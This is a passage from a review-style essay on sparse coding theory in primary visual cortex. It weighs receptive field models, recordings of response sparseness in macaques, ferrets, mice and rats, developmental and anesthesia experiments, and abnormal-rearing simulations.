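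The gains from larger dictionaries are limited. In Olshausen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy depended mainly on how many elements were active. About 25 active elements gave a signal-to-noise ratio of 13 decibels (an error of 5 percent) whether the dictionary was 2.5 or 5 times overcomplete. When Olshausen used the larger dictionaries to remove noise from images, the improvement was modest. Enlarging a dictionary seems to change the shapes of its elements more than it improves the description of the images.

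An overcomplete dictionary has many more weights to learn. With 1,024 elements for patches of 256 pixels, it has about 262,000, roughly ten times as many as a dictionary with 100 elements. Lörincz, Palotai and Szirtes point out in *Efficient Sparse Coding in Early Sensory Processing* that overcompleteness makes it computationally harder both to shape the processing channels and to use the large representation efficiently. A less obvious drawback is instability, because when many elements are similar, a slight shift of an edge can switch one off and another on. An overcomplete code can in principle let coefficients change smoothly as an image moves, but Olshausen and colleagues stress that the sparse coding objective doesn't guarantee this, and they had to add a separate penalty on changes over time.

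### Problems with the comparison

Preprocessing affects all these comparisons. When Bornschein and colleagues replaced their model of LGN filtering with ZCA whitening, the occlusive model learned fewer globular fields, and the Gabor-like fields of both on-off models became longer along their stripes. The occlusive model still learned many more globular fields than the linear one, as it did when both models had the same fixed sparsity and when on and off signals came in separate channels. The difference between the models is therefore more reliable than the share of globular fields in either one.

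The recordings are also selective. Experimenters who use oriented bars to find cells can easily miss those with round fields, and Bornschein and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier studies seldom reported them. Hubel and Wiesel, for example, found no concentric fields in the cortex of cats. Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues (2024, *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex*) also recorded from cats, but they used 32-channel probes, so most cells were not chosen for their response to a bar. They estimated the fields from responses to thousands of natural images and found many unoriented ones, though their sample included a neighboring visual area as well as V1.

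Excluding cells can also shift the distribution of shapes. Ringach left out cells whose phase drifted during the response, most of which preferred one direction of motion. He also counted a cell as simple only if its response to a moving grating rose and fell by more than its average. Nguyen and colleagues found a continuum from simple to complex cells, so any such cutoff is partly arbitrary, and moving it may change the distribution.

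Finally, a cell's measured receptive field depends on the stimulus. Small spots on the weak outer parts of the field may not bring the cell to its firing threshold, so the map comes out too small. Ringach suggested this as one reason why cat fields mapped with spots in an earlier study seemed to have fewer stripes than his monkey fields. *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry* (2009) compared the apparent fields of V1 neurons under two sets of stimuli with the same averages and pairwise correlations but different features. A purely linear cell should give the same map for both, but the maps of V1 cells differed. A fair comparison requires showing the model and the animal the same stimuli and analyzing both sets of responses in the same way, which few of these studies did.

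### How much does a good fit show?

The early models did not learn blob-shaped receptive fields, but any of several unrelated changes can produce them: measuring sparseness by the number of active units, modeling occlusion, or enlarging the dictionary. SAILnet, a network of spiking model neurons, has since learned varied shapes too. The presence of blobs in V1 therefore no longer favors any one of these explanations.

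Adjustable settings weaken the evidence further. Olshausen and colleagues obtained very different mixtures of shapes from the same objective by changing only the dictionary size and the sparsity. Anatomical estimates of the size are uncertain by a large factor, and there is no agreed way to measure the right sparsity. A researcher who tries enough combinations has a good chance of finding one that produces shapes like those of 70 cells scattered along a single curve. Bornschein and colleagues note that one of the linear models with many globular fields used the sparsity level that best matched the recorded distribution. This is apparently Rehn and Sommer's model, since Olshausen and colleagues made no such match. A fit obtained this way shows that the model can produce V1's shapes, but the fit isn't a prediction of them.

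Bornschein and colleagues' own model is less at risk of being tuned to match the recordings, because it infers its sparsity from the images alone. Their comparison is good evidence that blob-shaped receptive fields are more useful to a sparse code when it accounts for occlusion, but weaker evidence that V1 has such fields for this reason. The share of these fields that the model predicts depends on the preprocessing and was somewhat higher than the share in the recordings.

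A more demanding test would fix a model's settings using one kind of data and then predict another kind. Work on binocular vision shows how a model can fail such a test. *Ideal Binocular Disparity Detectors Learned Using Independent Subspace Analysis* (Hunter and Hibbard, 2016) describes earlier work that applied ICA to pairs of photographs taken from the positions of two eyes. The filters looked like binocular simple cells, but their preferred offsets between the two eyes' images were all whole or half multiples of the filter's wavelength. Recordings from mammals do not show this restriction.

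To test whether simple cells fit a linear or an occlusive model better, Bornschein and colleagues propose recording from several cells with receptive fields at the same place while showing two edges, first separately and then crossed. If the linear model is right, responses to the crossed edges should differ considerably from responses to the separate edges, because the model can describe the crossing with a new combination of elements. If the occlusive model is right, most of the cells that respond to each edge alone should also respond to the crossing.

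## How sparse are responses in visual cortex?

Receptive field shapes are only indirect evidence for sparse coding. A more direct test is to show an animal natural scenes and measure how concentrated its V1 responses are. Physiologists have done this since the 1990s, and their conclusions range from "super-sparse" to "distributed rather than strongly sparse".

### Recordings with electrodes

In 1997, Roland Baddeley and colleagues counted spikes in V1 of anesthetized cats and in inferotemporal cortex of awake macaques while the animals were shown videos of natural scenes. The counts were approximately exponentially distributed in both areas, as *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) notes. An exponential distribution, for which S is 0.5, has the highest entropy of any firing-rate distribution with the same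 mean, so a neuron that uses it can carry as much information as its average rate allows. This fits efficient coding with a limit on spikes, but a neuron's code could be sparser.

Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (2000), asked how sparseness depends on stimulus size. A V1 cell fires only when something appears in its classical receptive field, but stimuli in the surrounding region can raise or lower that response. They recorded from 61 neurons in two awake macaques, using movies that imitated what a neuron would receive as the eyes moved over a photograph. The movie patches were one to four times as wide as the classical receptive field.

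| Patch width (receptive fields) | Mean S | Mean S, averaged within fixations | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 8.7 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 10.2 |

The third column averages the response over each simulated fixation, which removes the brief bursts that follow an eye movement. These bursts account for some of the sparseness but not for its increase with patch width. The kurtosis is calculated from the pooled responses of all cells and movie frames, to estimate population sparseness from cells recorded at different times.

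The neurons' responses also became less alike as the patches grew. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to a movie as a vector and measured the angle between the vectors of pairs of neurons tested with nearly the same movie. The mean angle rose from 51 degrees for the smallest patches to 67 degrees for the largest. In 2002 they reported that stimulating the surround also increases the information each spike carries.

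The increase is more informative than any single value of S because only the patch changes, while the cells and the measure stay the same. But the increase may not be specific to natural scenes. In 22 neurons, sparseness did not differ significantly between random sequences of gratings and the movies. In mouse V1, *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* (2014) reports that responses were more selective with a natural surround than with one that had the same frequencies but random phases.

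Results from ferrets are harder to reconcile. Weliky, Fiser, Hunt and Wagner, in *Coding of natural scenes in primary visual cortex* (2003), recorded from the surface of the cortex and found high lifetime and population sparseness. Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson (2009), in *The Sparseness of Neuronal Responses in Ferret Primary Visual Cortex*, flashed photographs at anesthetized ferrets and found wide differences between neurons. Of 89 neurons, 12 responded to fewer than 5 percent of the images, but about half responded to more than a quarter of them. The responses also varied from one presentation to the next, which inflated the sparseness measures. Tolhurst and colleagues concluded that the responses don't fit a code in which neurons fire rarely but reliably.

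In 2011, Willmore, James Mazer and Gallant compared lifetime sparseness in macaque V1, V2 and V4 and found no increase from V1 to the later areas. An increase would be expected if each stage of the visual system made its code sparser.

### Half a percent of the cells

These electrode studies mostly recorded one or a few cells at a time, so researchers had to infer population sparseness. Calcium imaging can measure it directly. Calcium enters neurons when they fire, and a protein introduced into the cells glows more brightly as calcium rises, so a microscope can follow hundreds of neighboring cells at once. In 2014, Emmanouil Froudarakis and colleagues imaged up to 500 neurons in mouse V1 this way. The population responded more sparsely to natural movies than to movies without the higher-order structure of natural scenes, and the natural scenes were easier to decode from the responses.

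Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, made the first such measurement in awake monkeys. They imaged 1,225 neurons in one macaque and 982 in another, within a 0.85-millimeter-wide square of layer 2 of V1. The monkeys looked at a fixation point while 2,250 patches from natural photographs appeared, each shown three times, for one second each time.

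Tang and colleagues counted a cell as strongly active if its response exceeded half of its own highest response to any image in the set. Each image strongly activated an average of 6.0 of the 1,225 cells in the first monkey (0.49 percent) and 4.1 of the 982 cells in the second (0.42 percent). Almost every cell responded well to at least one image. The average cell was strongly active for 11 of the 2,250 images in the first monkey (0.49 percent) and 9.3 in the second (0.41 percent).

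With this criterion, the two sets of percentages have to agree, because averaging over images and averaging over cells both give the number of cell-image pairs above threshold divided by the number of all pairs. Their agreement therefore doesn't support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that lifetime sparseness is a fair guide to population sparseness. The two kinds of sparseness can still differ when measured by S, which has no such identity.

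They then asked how much information the strong responses carry. They used a classifier to try to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey had seen from the population's response to a single presentation. The classifier compared that response with the average response to each image on the other two presentations and chose the closest. Guessing would be right 0.04 percent of the time.

| Responses used | First monkey | Second monkey |
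|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 38% |
| Strongest 0.5 percent only | 28% | 21% |

The strongest 0.5 percent of responses were enough to reach about half of the achievable accuracy. Removing only those responses also cut accuracy by about half, and removing the strongest 5 percent reduced it almost to zero. But reaching 99 percent of the achievable accuracy took the strongest 40 percent of responses in the first monkey and 30 percent in the second. The weaker responses therefore also carry information, which neurons that read only the strongest responses would miss.

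Tang and colleagues ranked responses by absolute size across all cells, so the strongest 0.5 percent are not quite the same responses as those above half-maximum. When they ranked each response relative to its own cell's peak, they needed the top 1.5 percent to reach half of the achievable accuracy. The result probably also depends on the classifier, which measured closeness by squared differences, so a difference ten times as large counted a hundred times as much. A classifier that weighted cells by their reliability might get more information from the weak responses.

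### Why half-maximum gives small percentages

The half-maximum threshold is half of a cell's strongest response to any image in the set, so adding images can raise the threshold but never lower it.

Suppose a cell's responses follow an exponential distribution, like the spike counts that Baddeley and colleagues found. The largest of N responses is then, on average, about ln N + 0.58 times the mean response. The share of responses above half of that value is approximately

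e^(−(ln N + 0.58)/2) ≈ 0.75/√N

| Images shown | Average largest response (multiples of the mean) | Share above half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 23% |
| 100 | 5.2 | 7.5% |
| 2,250 | 8.3 | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 14.4 | 0.07% |

The cell is equally selective in every row, and its S stays near 0.5. With 2,250 images, as in the macaque experiment, it would respond above half its maximum to 1.6 percent of them, about three times the 0.5 percent that Tang and colleagues measured. Their cells therefore appear to be more selective than an exponential cell, but by much less than that figure suggests on its own.

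Tang and colleagues describe the responses they recorded as ten times sparser than earlier recordings implied. If the earlier recordings used fewer images, some of that difference comes from the number of images. For the exponential cell, going from 100 to 2,250 images cuts the percentage almost fivefold with no other change.

### Evidence for a more distributed code

Yoshida and Ohki (2020), in *Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons*, imaged V1 in mice, mostly under anesthesia, while flashing 200 natural images. They counted a cell as responding if its change in fluorescence was statistically significant and exceeded 10 percent. By this criterion, 85 percent of the cells responded to at least one image, but a typical image activated only 2.5 percent. A grating moving in a given direction activated 12.5 percent, so unresponsive cells do not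 explain the low figure for natural images.

In the same recordings, population sparseness S was only 0.36. S can be this low even when few cells respond strongly, because it includes the small responses that a count of responsive cells ignores. For example, if 25 of 1,000 cells respond to an image at 6.5 units and the other 975 at 1 unit, S is 0.36. If the 975 were silent, S would be 0.98.

Yoshida and Ohki could reconstruct an image from a small number of highly responsive cells, and adding the remaining cells made the reconstruction slightly worse. A difference in tasks may explain why weaker responses improved accuracy in the macaque study but not here. The macaque task was to pick an image from a list, while this one was to rebuild its pixels, and extra cells give a fitted reconstruction more noise to fit. The reconstructions were also rough, with a typical correlation of 0.33 with the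 original pixels when all cells were included.

Karantzas and colleagues, by contrast, classed most of the V1 neurons they analyzed as non-sparse. They used electrode recordings from two awake macaques to train networks to predict each neuron's responses, and kept the 443 of 453 neurons for which the predictions were good enough. They then used the networks to predict responses to 1.2 million images, far more than anyone could show a monkey. They measured lifetime sparseness by skewness, which is high when a few responses are much larger than the rest. Of the 443 neurons, 315 had a skewness below 2, which was their criterion for non-sparse.

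Many of the non-sparse neurons fired steadily even when the screen was gray. Some features raised this firing and other, specific features lowered it, which Karantzas and colleagues call dual-feature selectivity. Mouse V1 also has such neurons. They can signal by firing less as well as by firing more, which a mostly silent feature detector cannot do. However, these results depend on the networks' predictions, and the predicted skewness of V1 neurons correlated at only 0.54 with the skewness of their recorded responses to 75 test images.

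The skewness cutoff of 2 also affects how sparse the responses appear. An exponential distribution has a skewness of exactly 2, so the exponential cell from the table above is on the border of "non-sparse" by this measure. The same cell has a middling S of 0.5 and would respond strongly to only 1.6 percent of the images in the macaque imaging experiment. Depending on the measure, one could call it distributed or very sparse.

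In 2019, Carsen Stringer and colleagues imaged about 10,000 neurons at a time in V1 of awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images, then computed the principal components of the population's responses. The variance of the nth component fell roughly as 1/n. A white code would have equal variance in every component, so V1 does not fully decorrelate its responses. The 1/n decline remained when they whitened the images. They also proved that if the variance fell more slowly, tiny changes in an image could dominate the population's response.

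This result shows a limit on how much redundancy V1 removes, but it doesn't determine how sparse the responses are. Populations with the same spectrum can have response distributions with very different tails, as with whitened images.

### Other reasons the studies disagree

| Recording | Animal and state | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinje and Gallant | macaque, awake | electrodes, movies | S of 0.41 to 0.62 |
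| Tolhurst and colleagues | ferret, anesthetized | electrodes, flashed photographs | 13% of cells respond to under 5% of images |
| Tang and colleagues | macaque, awake | calcium imaging, one-second images | about 0.5% of cells above half-maximum |
| Yoshida and Ohki | mouse, mostly anesthetized | calcium imaging, flashed images | 2.5% of cells respond; S of 0.36 |
| Karantzas and colleagues | macaque, awake | electrodes and predictive networks | 71% of cells have skewness below 2 |

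These studies differ in which cells they include, as well as in their measures and thresholds. Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues (2013), in *Sparse coding model captures V1 population response statistics to natural movies*, note that recording one cell at a time favors highly responsive cells, because experimenters tend to pass over cells that rarely fire. This makes the population's responses look less sparse than they are. Imaging reduces the bias but does not remove it. Tang and colleagues located cells by their responses to the images, so they did not count cells that never responded. Including those cells would lower the percentage further.

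Sparseness can also depend on the cells' layer and type. Tang and colleagues imaged only layer 2. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022) compared flashed images with free viewing in awake macaques and found that free viewing significantly increased lifetime sparseness only in the upper layers (*Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*). In cats, according to *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* (2013), natural scenes may make responses sparser only in excitatory cells, since other work found the opposite in inhibitory cells.

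Calcium signals are an imperfect substitute for spikes. GCaMP5, the indicator that Tang and colleagues used, responds in proportion to firing between 10 and 150 spikes per second but can miss lower rates. Tolhurst and colleagues recorded a median rate of 4.1 spikes per second in ferrets. If much of the activity in macaque V1 is also this weak, imaging would miss part of what an electrode detects, including reductions in firing below a low baseline. Partly for this reason, Tang and colleagues chose the half-maximum criterion over S, which is sensitive to weak responses and to errors in the baseline. An indicator can also make a code look less sparse if it saturates at high firing rates, because saturation flattens the peaks. Tang and colleagues point out that GCaMP6, used in the earlier mouse work, saturates above 60 to 80 spikes per second.

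Measured sparseness also depends on the stimulus. Tang and colleagues' images were 4 degrees wide, while the cells' receptive fields measured 0.2 to 0.8 degrees, so the images covered much of the surround. Vinje and Gallant's results suggest that this increases sparseness. Experiments with flashed images may also miss responses that occur in ordinary vision. Of the 217 neurons that Ito and colleagues recorded, 53 percent responded when an image appeared, but 86 percent responded when the monkey moved its eyes to a new point in the image. Anesthesia also complicates the measurements, since Berkes and colleagues found higher sparseness in anesthetized rats than in awake ones.

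### The cost of spikes

Firing uses energy, which is a reason to expect low activity whatever the code is for. In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin estimated that about 47 percent of the energy used for signaling in rodent gray matter goes to spikes and 34 percent to the effects of glutamate on receiving cells. Both increase with firing, and they predicted codes in which at most 15 percent of neurons are active at once. In 2003, Peter Lennie made a similar calculation for human cortex and concluded that possibly fewer than 1 percent of neurons can be substantially active at the same time.

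Because each spike uses energy, the energy supply limits the average firing rate. If it allows an average of 0.5 spikes per second per neuron, for example, then 1 percent of the neurons can fire at 50 spikes per second while the others stay silent. Tang and colleagues cite Lennie's limit as consistent with their result. But energy limits only the total number of spikes, and every neuron could fire at 0.5 spikes per second for the same energy. Favoring the sparse arrangement requires a further reason, such as speed, because a receiving cell would have to wait seconds to detect a change in a neuron that fires once every two seconds.

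The estimates also differ too much to serve as a standard for V1. The median firing rate that Tolhurst and colleagues measured in ferrets was slightly higher than the metabolic prediction, and rates in macaque visual areas during a demanding task have exceeded it too. Neither result rules out the prediction, because the brain can use more energy in an active area and less elsewhere, and because electrode recordings oversample active cells.

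### Could any value confirm sparse coding?

Berkes and colleagues called the evidence for optimal sparse coding inconclusive, mostly because there were no reference values for judging measured sparseness. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, which introduced the SAILnet model, likewise finds no obvious absolute standard for sparseness. Sparse coding theory doesn't provide one, because its predictions vary with the penalty λ and the dictionary size.

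A second problem is that selective neurons produce sparse responses even if nothing has optimized them for sparseness. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is the output of a single linear filter, with negative values set to zero. For Gaussian noise, its lifetime sparseness S is 1 − 1/π, or about 0.68. If the filter's output has a double-exponential distribution, roughly like that of a Gabor-like filter on natural images, S is 0.75. Both values are higher than the 0.62 that Vinje and Gallant measured with their largest patches, so a value of 0.6 does not require competition between neurons or a sparsity penalty. The comparison does not show that V1 is less sparse than its filters, because real neurons also fire spontaneously, which lowers S.

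Exponentially distributed firing rates don't show that a cell is tuned to natural scenes either. A common model of a complex cell squares the outputs of two filters, whose stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle, and adds the squares. If the two outputs are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, the sum has an exactly exponential distribution. The model therefore gives an S of 0.5 for Gaussian noise, without any tuning to natural scenes.

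Even a very low percentage of active cells would be evidence against a dense code, but it would not establish sparse coding, because an animal could have highly selective cells simply because they help it recognize things. Sparse coding also claims that cells compete to represent the image, so the evidence has to come from how responses change together or with context. Vinje and Gallant's surround effects are evidence of this kind, and Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, reproduced many such effects with a sparse coding model.

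Zhu, Stevenson and colleagues recorded many cells at once in V1 of anesthetized cats during natural movies. They compared the responses with those of a sparse coding model and of independent filters followed by a nonlinearity. Both models predicted the nearly exponential distribution of firing rates across the population, but only the sparse coding model also predicted that correlations between cells would be small regardless of how much their receptive fields overlapped. The data came from only two recording sessions.

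## Does the cortex become sparser as it develops?

No single value of sparseness can confirm sparse coding, but comparing two states of the same cortex can test it. Berkes and colleagues derived two such comparisons from the theory. If V1 learns by optimizing sparseness, its responses should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience. If V1 neurons compete through their connections to represent the image, disrupting those connections should make the responses less sparse.

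They first checked that a sparse coding model behaves this way, since it is trained to minimize a cost function and not to maximize the sparseness measures directly. They trained a model with 48 elements on image patches reduced to 36 dimensions, and tested it on new patches at several stages of training. Because real neurons respond differently from trial to trial, they sampled the model neurons' activity at random from the probable codes for each image instead of using the single best code. Population and lifetime sparseness both rose steadily during training.

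### Ferrets from eye opening to adulthood

Ferrets open their eyes about a month after birth. Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 in 15 awake ferrets between 29 and 151 days old. They used a row of 16 electrodes and recorded while the animals watched the trailer for *The Matrix*. All three measures of sparseness fell significantly with age.

| Measure | Rank correlation with age |
|---|---|
| Lifetime sparseness | −0.65 |
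| Population sparseness | −0.75 |
| Activity sparseness | −0.79 |

The electrodes' signals also became more dependent on one another. Their multi-information, the measure that Eichhorn and colleagues used to compare ICA with whitening, correlated with age at 0.73. Berkes and colleagues think this growing dependence caused the fall in population sparseness. The dependence is also a problem for redundancy reduction, which predicts that experience makes neurons more independent.

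Each electrode usually picked up several neighboring cells, and pooling cells makes activity look less sparse. Berkes and colleagues separated spikes from noise with a voltage threshold set by hand for each electrode. They treat their sparseness values as lower bounds and argue that comparisons between ages still hold. But those comparisons require an electrode to pick up about the same number of active cells at every age. If each cell fires independently in 5 percent of time bins, an electrode that detects three cells is active in 14 percent of bins, and one that detects six is active in 26 percent. An increase in the number of detectable cells would therefore look like a loss of sparseness.

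The result also depends heavily on the youngest animals, aged 29 or 30 days, because every significant difference between age groups involves them. *Early Development of Network Oscillations in the Ferret Visual Cortex* reports that spontaneous activity comes in bursts separated by relative silence before eye opening and is more continuous afterwards. One of its examples of bursting is from a 29-day-old ferret. If the youngest animals in the sparseness study still had such bursts, their lifetime sparseness would be high whatever the cells were encoding.

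### Sparseness under anesthesia

The second prediction depends on explaining away, in which inhibition between units keeps them from each describing the whole input. Suppose two units describe a single number, y = x₁ + 1.3·x₂, and y is 2. The sparse solutions use one unit, with either x₁ = 2 or x₂ = 1.54. If we halve the inhibition and leave out the sparse prior, the units settle at x₁ = 1.33 and x₂ = 1.03, which overestimates y as 2.67. When Berkes and colleagues weakened the corresponding connections in their trained model, all the sparseness measures fell.

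To weaken them in an animal, they used the anesthetic isoflurane, assuming that it disrupts connections within the cortex and feedback from higher areas but leaves the input to V1 mostly intact. To support this, they cite evidence that V1 cells remain about as selective for orientation, frequency and direction under anesthesia, while effects of context, such as the separation of figure from ground, disappear.

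They recorded 39 units, most of them again groups of cells, from three adult rats. The rats were shown a film of a walk through the woods while awake and at four depths of anesthesia. All three measures of sparseness rose with the dose of anesthetic, contrary to the prediction. Visual signals still reached the cortex under anesthesia. The response to a flashing screen weakened, but so did the background activity, and their ratio did not change significantly.

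The result counts against sparse coding only if isoflurane weakens the competition between neurons. Hentschke and colleagues (2005), whom Berkes and colleagues cite, found that anesthetics of this kind strongly reduce firing and increase inhibition through GABA-A receptors. Neurons in a sparse coding network compete by inhibiting one another, so the drug might strengthen the competition instead.

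A general drop in excitability could also raise sparseness. Subtracting 1 spike per second from each of the rates (4, 2, 1, 1) gives (3, 1, 0, 0) and raises S from 0.36 to 0.80, with no change in how the cells interact. In deep anesthesia, the cortex was mostly silent between occasional large bursts, which would raise lifetime sparseness further. But bursts can't be the whole explanation, because lifetime sparseness was already higher under very light anesthesia, when cortical activity was still constant.

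### How a sparse coding model can lose sparseness

Joel Zylberberg and Michael DeWeese answered the ferret result in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*. They used SAILnet, a spiking network in which each neuron adjusts its threshold to keep its average firing rate at a target. To imitate the ferret recordings, they summed the activity of random groups of eight neurons.

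They trained the network twice, with the same target rate, learning rates and images. In one run, the neurons started with high thresholds and strong mutual inhibition. They fired very rarely at first, and all three sparseness measures fell as the thresholds came down. In the other run, thresholds and inhibition started low, and sparseness rose. The two networks ended with very similar sparseness, and their receptive fields matched 250 macaque fields equally well.

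The original 1996 model can also become more or less sparse during training, depending on its starting elements. Zylberberg and DeWeese ran its published code and changed only those elements. Long starting elements shrank during training and sparseness rose, while elements that started ten times shorter grew and sparseness fell. Short elements make the code sparser because they need larger coefficients, which the penalty discourages. For example, with the absolute-value penalty and λ = 0.1, an element whose match with the image is 0.15 becomes active if no other element competes with it. At half the length, its match is 0.075, so it stays inactive.

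The ferret data therefore do not refute sparse coding. A network can minimize the sparse coding objective and still become less sparse, if it starts out sparser than the state in which it settles. But this means the theory does not predict whether sparseness rises or falls with age, so neither trend would support or refute it. Zylberberg and DeWeese also say that such trends are not very informative about the objective.

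Their explanation requires V1 to be sparser at eye opening than in its settled state, and one can look in V1 for the causes of declining sparseness that SAILnet suggests. The evidence for these causes in mice is mixed. *Postnatal development of electrophysiological and morphological properties* found that neurons in two layers of V1 become less excitable after eye opening, whereas the SAILnet neurons that lost sparseness became more excitable. Guan, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Eye opening differentially modulates inhibitory synaptic transmission in the developing visual cortex*, found that at eye opening, one type of interneuron starts to inhibit excitatory cells less and another starts to inhibit them more.

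The reply also leaves some of the original findings unexplained. SAILnet's inhibitory connections learn to reduce correlations between neurons, but dependence between neurons in the ferrets increased. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that this conflicts with redundancy reduction, and that the difference between awake and anesthetized V1 may be a further challenge.

### Spontaneous waves in mice

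A mouse study published the same year as the ferret result appears to contradict it. In *Sparsification of neuronal activity in the visual cortex at eye-opening*, Rochefort, Garaschuk and colleagues (2009) used calcium imaging to follow the slow waves of activity that sweep through the visual cortex without any stimulus. Before eye opening, more than 75 percent of the neurons were active in each wave. The share was 36 percent a day after eye opening and 12 percent in adults.

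When Rochefort and colleagues raised mice in the dark, the waves still became sparse, but three to four days later. The researchers concluded that intrinsic factors mainly drive this change and that experience modulates them.

The waves became sparser only in that each one involved fewer cells. They also became more frequent, from about 0.01 per second when they first appeared to about 0.5 per second in adults, so an average cell takes part in waves more often as the mouse matures. At 75 percent participation and the early frequency, a cell would join a wave about once every 133 seconds. At 12 percent and the adult frequency, it would join one about every 17 seconds.

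The ferret and mouse measurements bear on different questions. Sparse coding concerns how neurons describe an input, so evoked activity is the relevant evidence. For a blank image, the best code in the 1996 model sets every coefficient to zero, so the model doesn't predict how many cells should join a spontaneous wave. *Adaptation of spontaneous activity in the developing visual cortex*, which models spontaneous events that become sparser before eye opening, also notes that these events are hard to relate to efficient sparse coding.

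Spontaneous activity could still be relevant to a different theory, in which V1 learns a prior for its inputs and spontaneous activity reflects that prior. According to Zylberberg and DeWeese, Berkes and colleagues later found that spontaneous and evoked activity in V1 become more alike with age, which may support this theory.

### Later recordings of evoked responses

Even in ferrets, it is not settled whether evoked activity becomes sparser or denser with age. Smith, Sederberg and colleagues (2015), in *The development of cortical circuits for motion discrimination*, found that visual stimulation activates a high density of neurons at eye opening, which they class as an immaturity. This suggests that responses become sparser with age. They imaged individual cells, which avoids the problem of pooling, but they were studying how the cortex distinguishes directions of motion, not how it responds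 to a movie.

More recent ferret recordings are more consistent with the increase in dependence. Sigrid Trägenap reports that responses at eye opening are strong but highly variable, and that within a week of normal vision they become reliable and low-dimensional. In a low-dimensional response, cells vary together in a few patterns, so their activity is partly redundant. This redundancy can help when individual cells are noisy, as in the retina.

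Kowalewski, Kauttonen and colleagues, in *Development of natural scene representation in primary visual cortex*, studied how early experience affects V1 in mice. According to the summary Kuhlman (2020) published with their data, experience reduces the number of neurons needed to encode gratings effectively but makes V1 more responsive to features of natural scenes. Whether the cortex seems to become sparser may therefore depend on the stimuli used to test it.

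Sparseness can also change in adults. In *Passive Exposure Sparsifies Neural Activity in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Homann, Kim and colleagues showed four awake mice the same loop of four artificial images for about an hour a day over six days. Population sparseness, which averaged 0.82, rose significantly, and correlations between cells fell. Responses declined in the weaker cells but not in the most active ones. This fits Barlow's prediction that neurons should respond less to familiar stimuli, but it is weak evidence that the code for each image became sparser, because Homann and colleagues calculated sparseness from each cell's response to the whole loop. This measure would also rise if the difference between generally strong and weak cells grew.

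Changes in how the surround affects sparseness provide better evidence. *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* reports recordings from anesthetized mice shown a natural movie either in the receptive field alone or in the surround as well. Adding the natural surround raised lifetime sparseness by 7.5 percent in mature mice but by only 3.0 percent in mice whose eyes had opened within the previous five days. A surround with random phases raised it by only 3.7 percent in mature mice, but in the young mice the two kinds of surround had similar effects.

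Mature mice raised in the dark did not distinguish between the two surrounds either. The preference for natural surrounds therefore seems to require visual experience, although darkness may also delay development in general. This finding is closer to the claims of sparse coding than the overall trends are, because it concerns how interactions between parts of an image depend on the structure of natural scenes. It doesn't show that the interactions minimize a sparse coding objective.

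### Changing what young animals see

Some of V1's structure develops without visual experience. According to the review *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development*, neurons in cats and ferrets are already selective for orientation at eye opening, even in ferrets raised in the dark. Experience sharpens this selectivity, and selectivity for the direction of motion depends on it. So a model that starts from random elements and learns everything from photographs can't be a literal account of development, but it may still predict how unusual input changes the outcome.

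Hunt and colleagues tested this against decades of experiments on cats. They trained ICA, K-means and a "product of experts", which combines many filters with heavy-tailed outputs, on pairs of patches from stereo photographs. They altered the patches to imitate six kinds of abnormal rearing. For four of these, the table compares the results in cats with those of the product-of-experts model. After normal training, 17 percent of that model's units respond to only one eye.

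| Rearing | Recordings from cats | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal contours for one eye, vertical for the other | over half of cells respond to one eye in most studies | 31% of units respond to one eye |
| One eye covered at a time, alternating | 55% to 91% of cells respond to one eye | 89% of units respond to one eye |
| One eye always covered | almost no cells respond to the covered eye | no unit prefers the covered eye |
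| Eyes misaligned | about 80% of cells respond to one eye | 2% of units are strongly binocular |

The other two conditions were exposure to a single orientation and covering one eye for most of the day. With a single orientation, the model overrepresented that orientation and became more sharply tuned to it. Recordings have given conflicting results on the sharpening, but *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* found it in kittens that wore goggles, along with broader tuning for other orientations. When the covered eye received normal input 10 percent of the time, responses to that eye recovered substantially in the product-of-experts model but much less in ICA, perhaps because ICA had half as many units.

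Like Saxe and colleagues' goggle simulations, these matches do little to show what V1 optimizes. Covering one eye or misaligning the eyes makes their signals less correlated, and a Hebbian rule is sensitive to that correlation whether or not the rule favors sparse outputs. The simulations with restricted orientations also needed 10 percent normal images to keep oriented responses from collapsing. Hunt and colleagues suggest that these normal images could stand in for the structure present before eye opening, but they have not shown this.

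The timing of visual experience also matters. Griswold and Van Hooser (2025), in *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, opened ferrets' eyes early and recorded from V1 after a critical period for plasticity had ended. Many cells had abnormal tuning for how fast a stimulus changes, spontaneous activity was much higher than normal, and orientation selectivity was slightly higher. A model that depends only on the statistics of its training images cannot predict that the same visual world will have different effects at different ages.

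To test sparsity more directly, Hunt and colleagues propose raising animals with "sparse noise", in which every pixel varies independently and a few take extreme values. In their models, sparse noise produced small, mostly unoriented receptive fields, even when half of the training images were natural. Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance had much less effect. Neither kind of noise has correlations between pixels, so the comparison isolates the effect of heavy tails. If animals raised with the two kinds of noise developed similar fields, that would count against any theory in which V1 learns by seeking heavy-tailed features, including the nonlinear Hebbian rules. If only sparse noise produced small, unoriented fields, that would support all of these theories, not sparse coding in particular.

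## How could neurons compute a sparse code?

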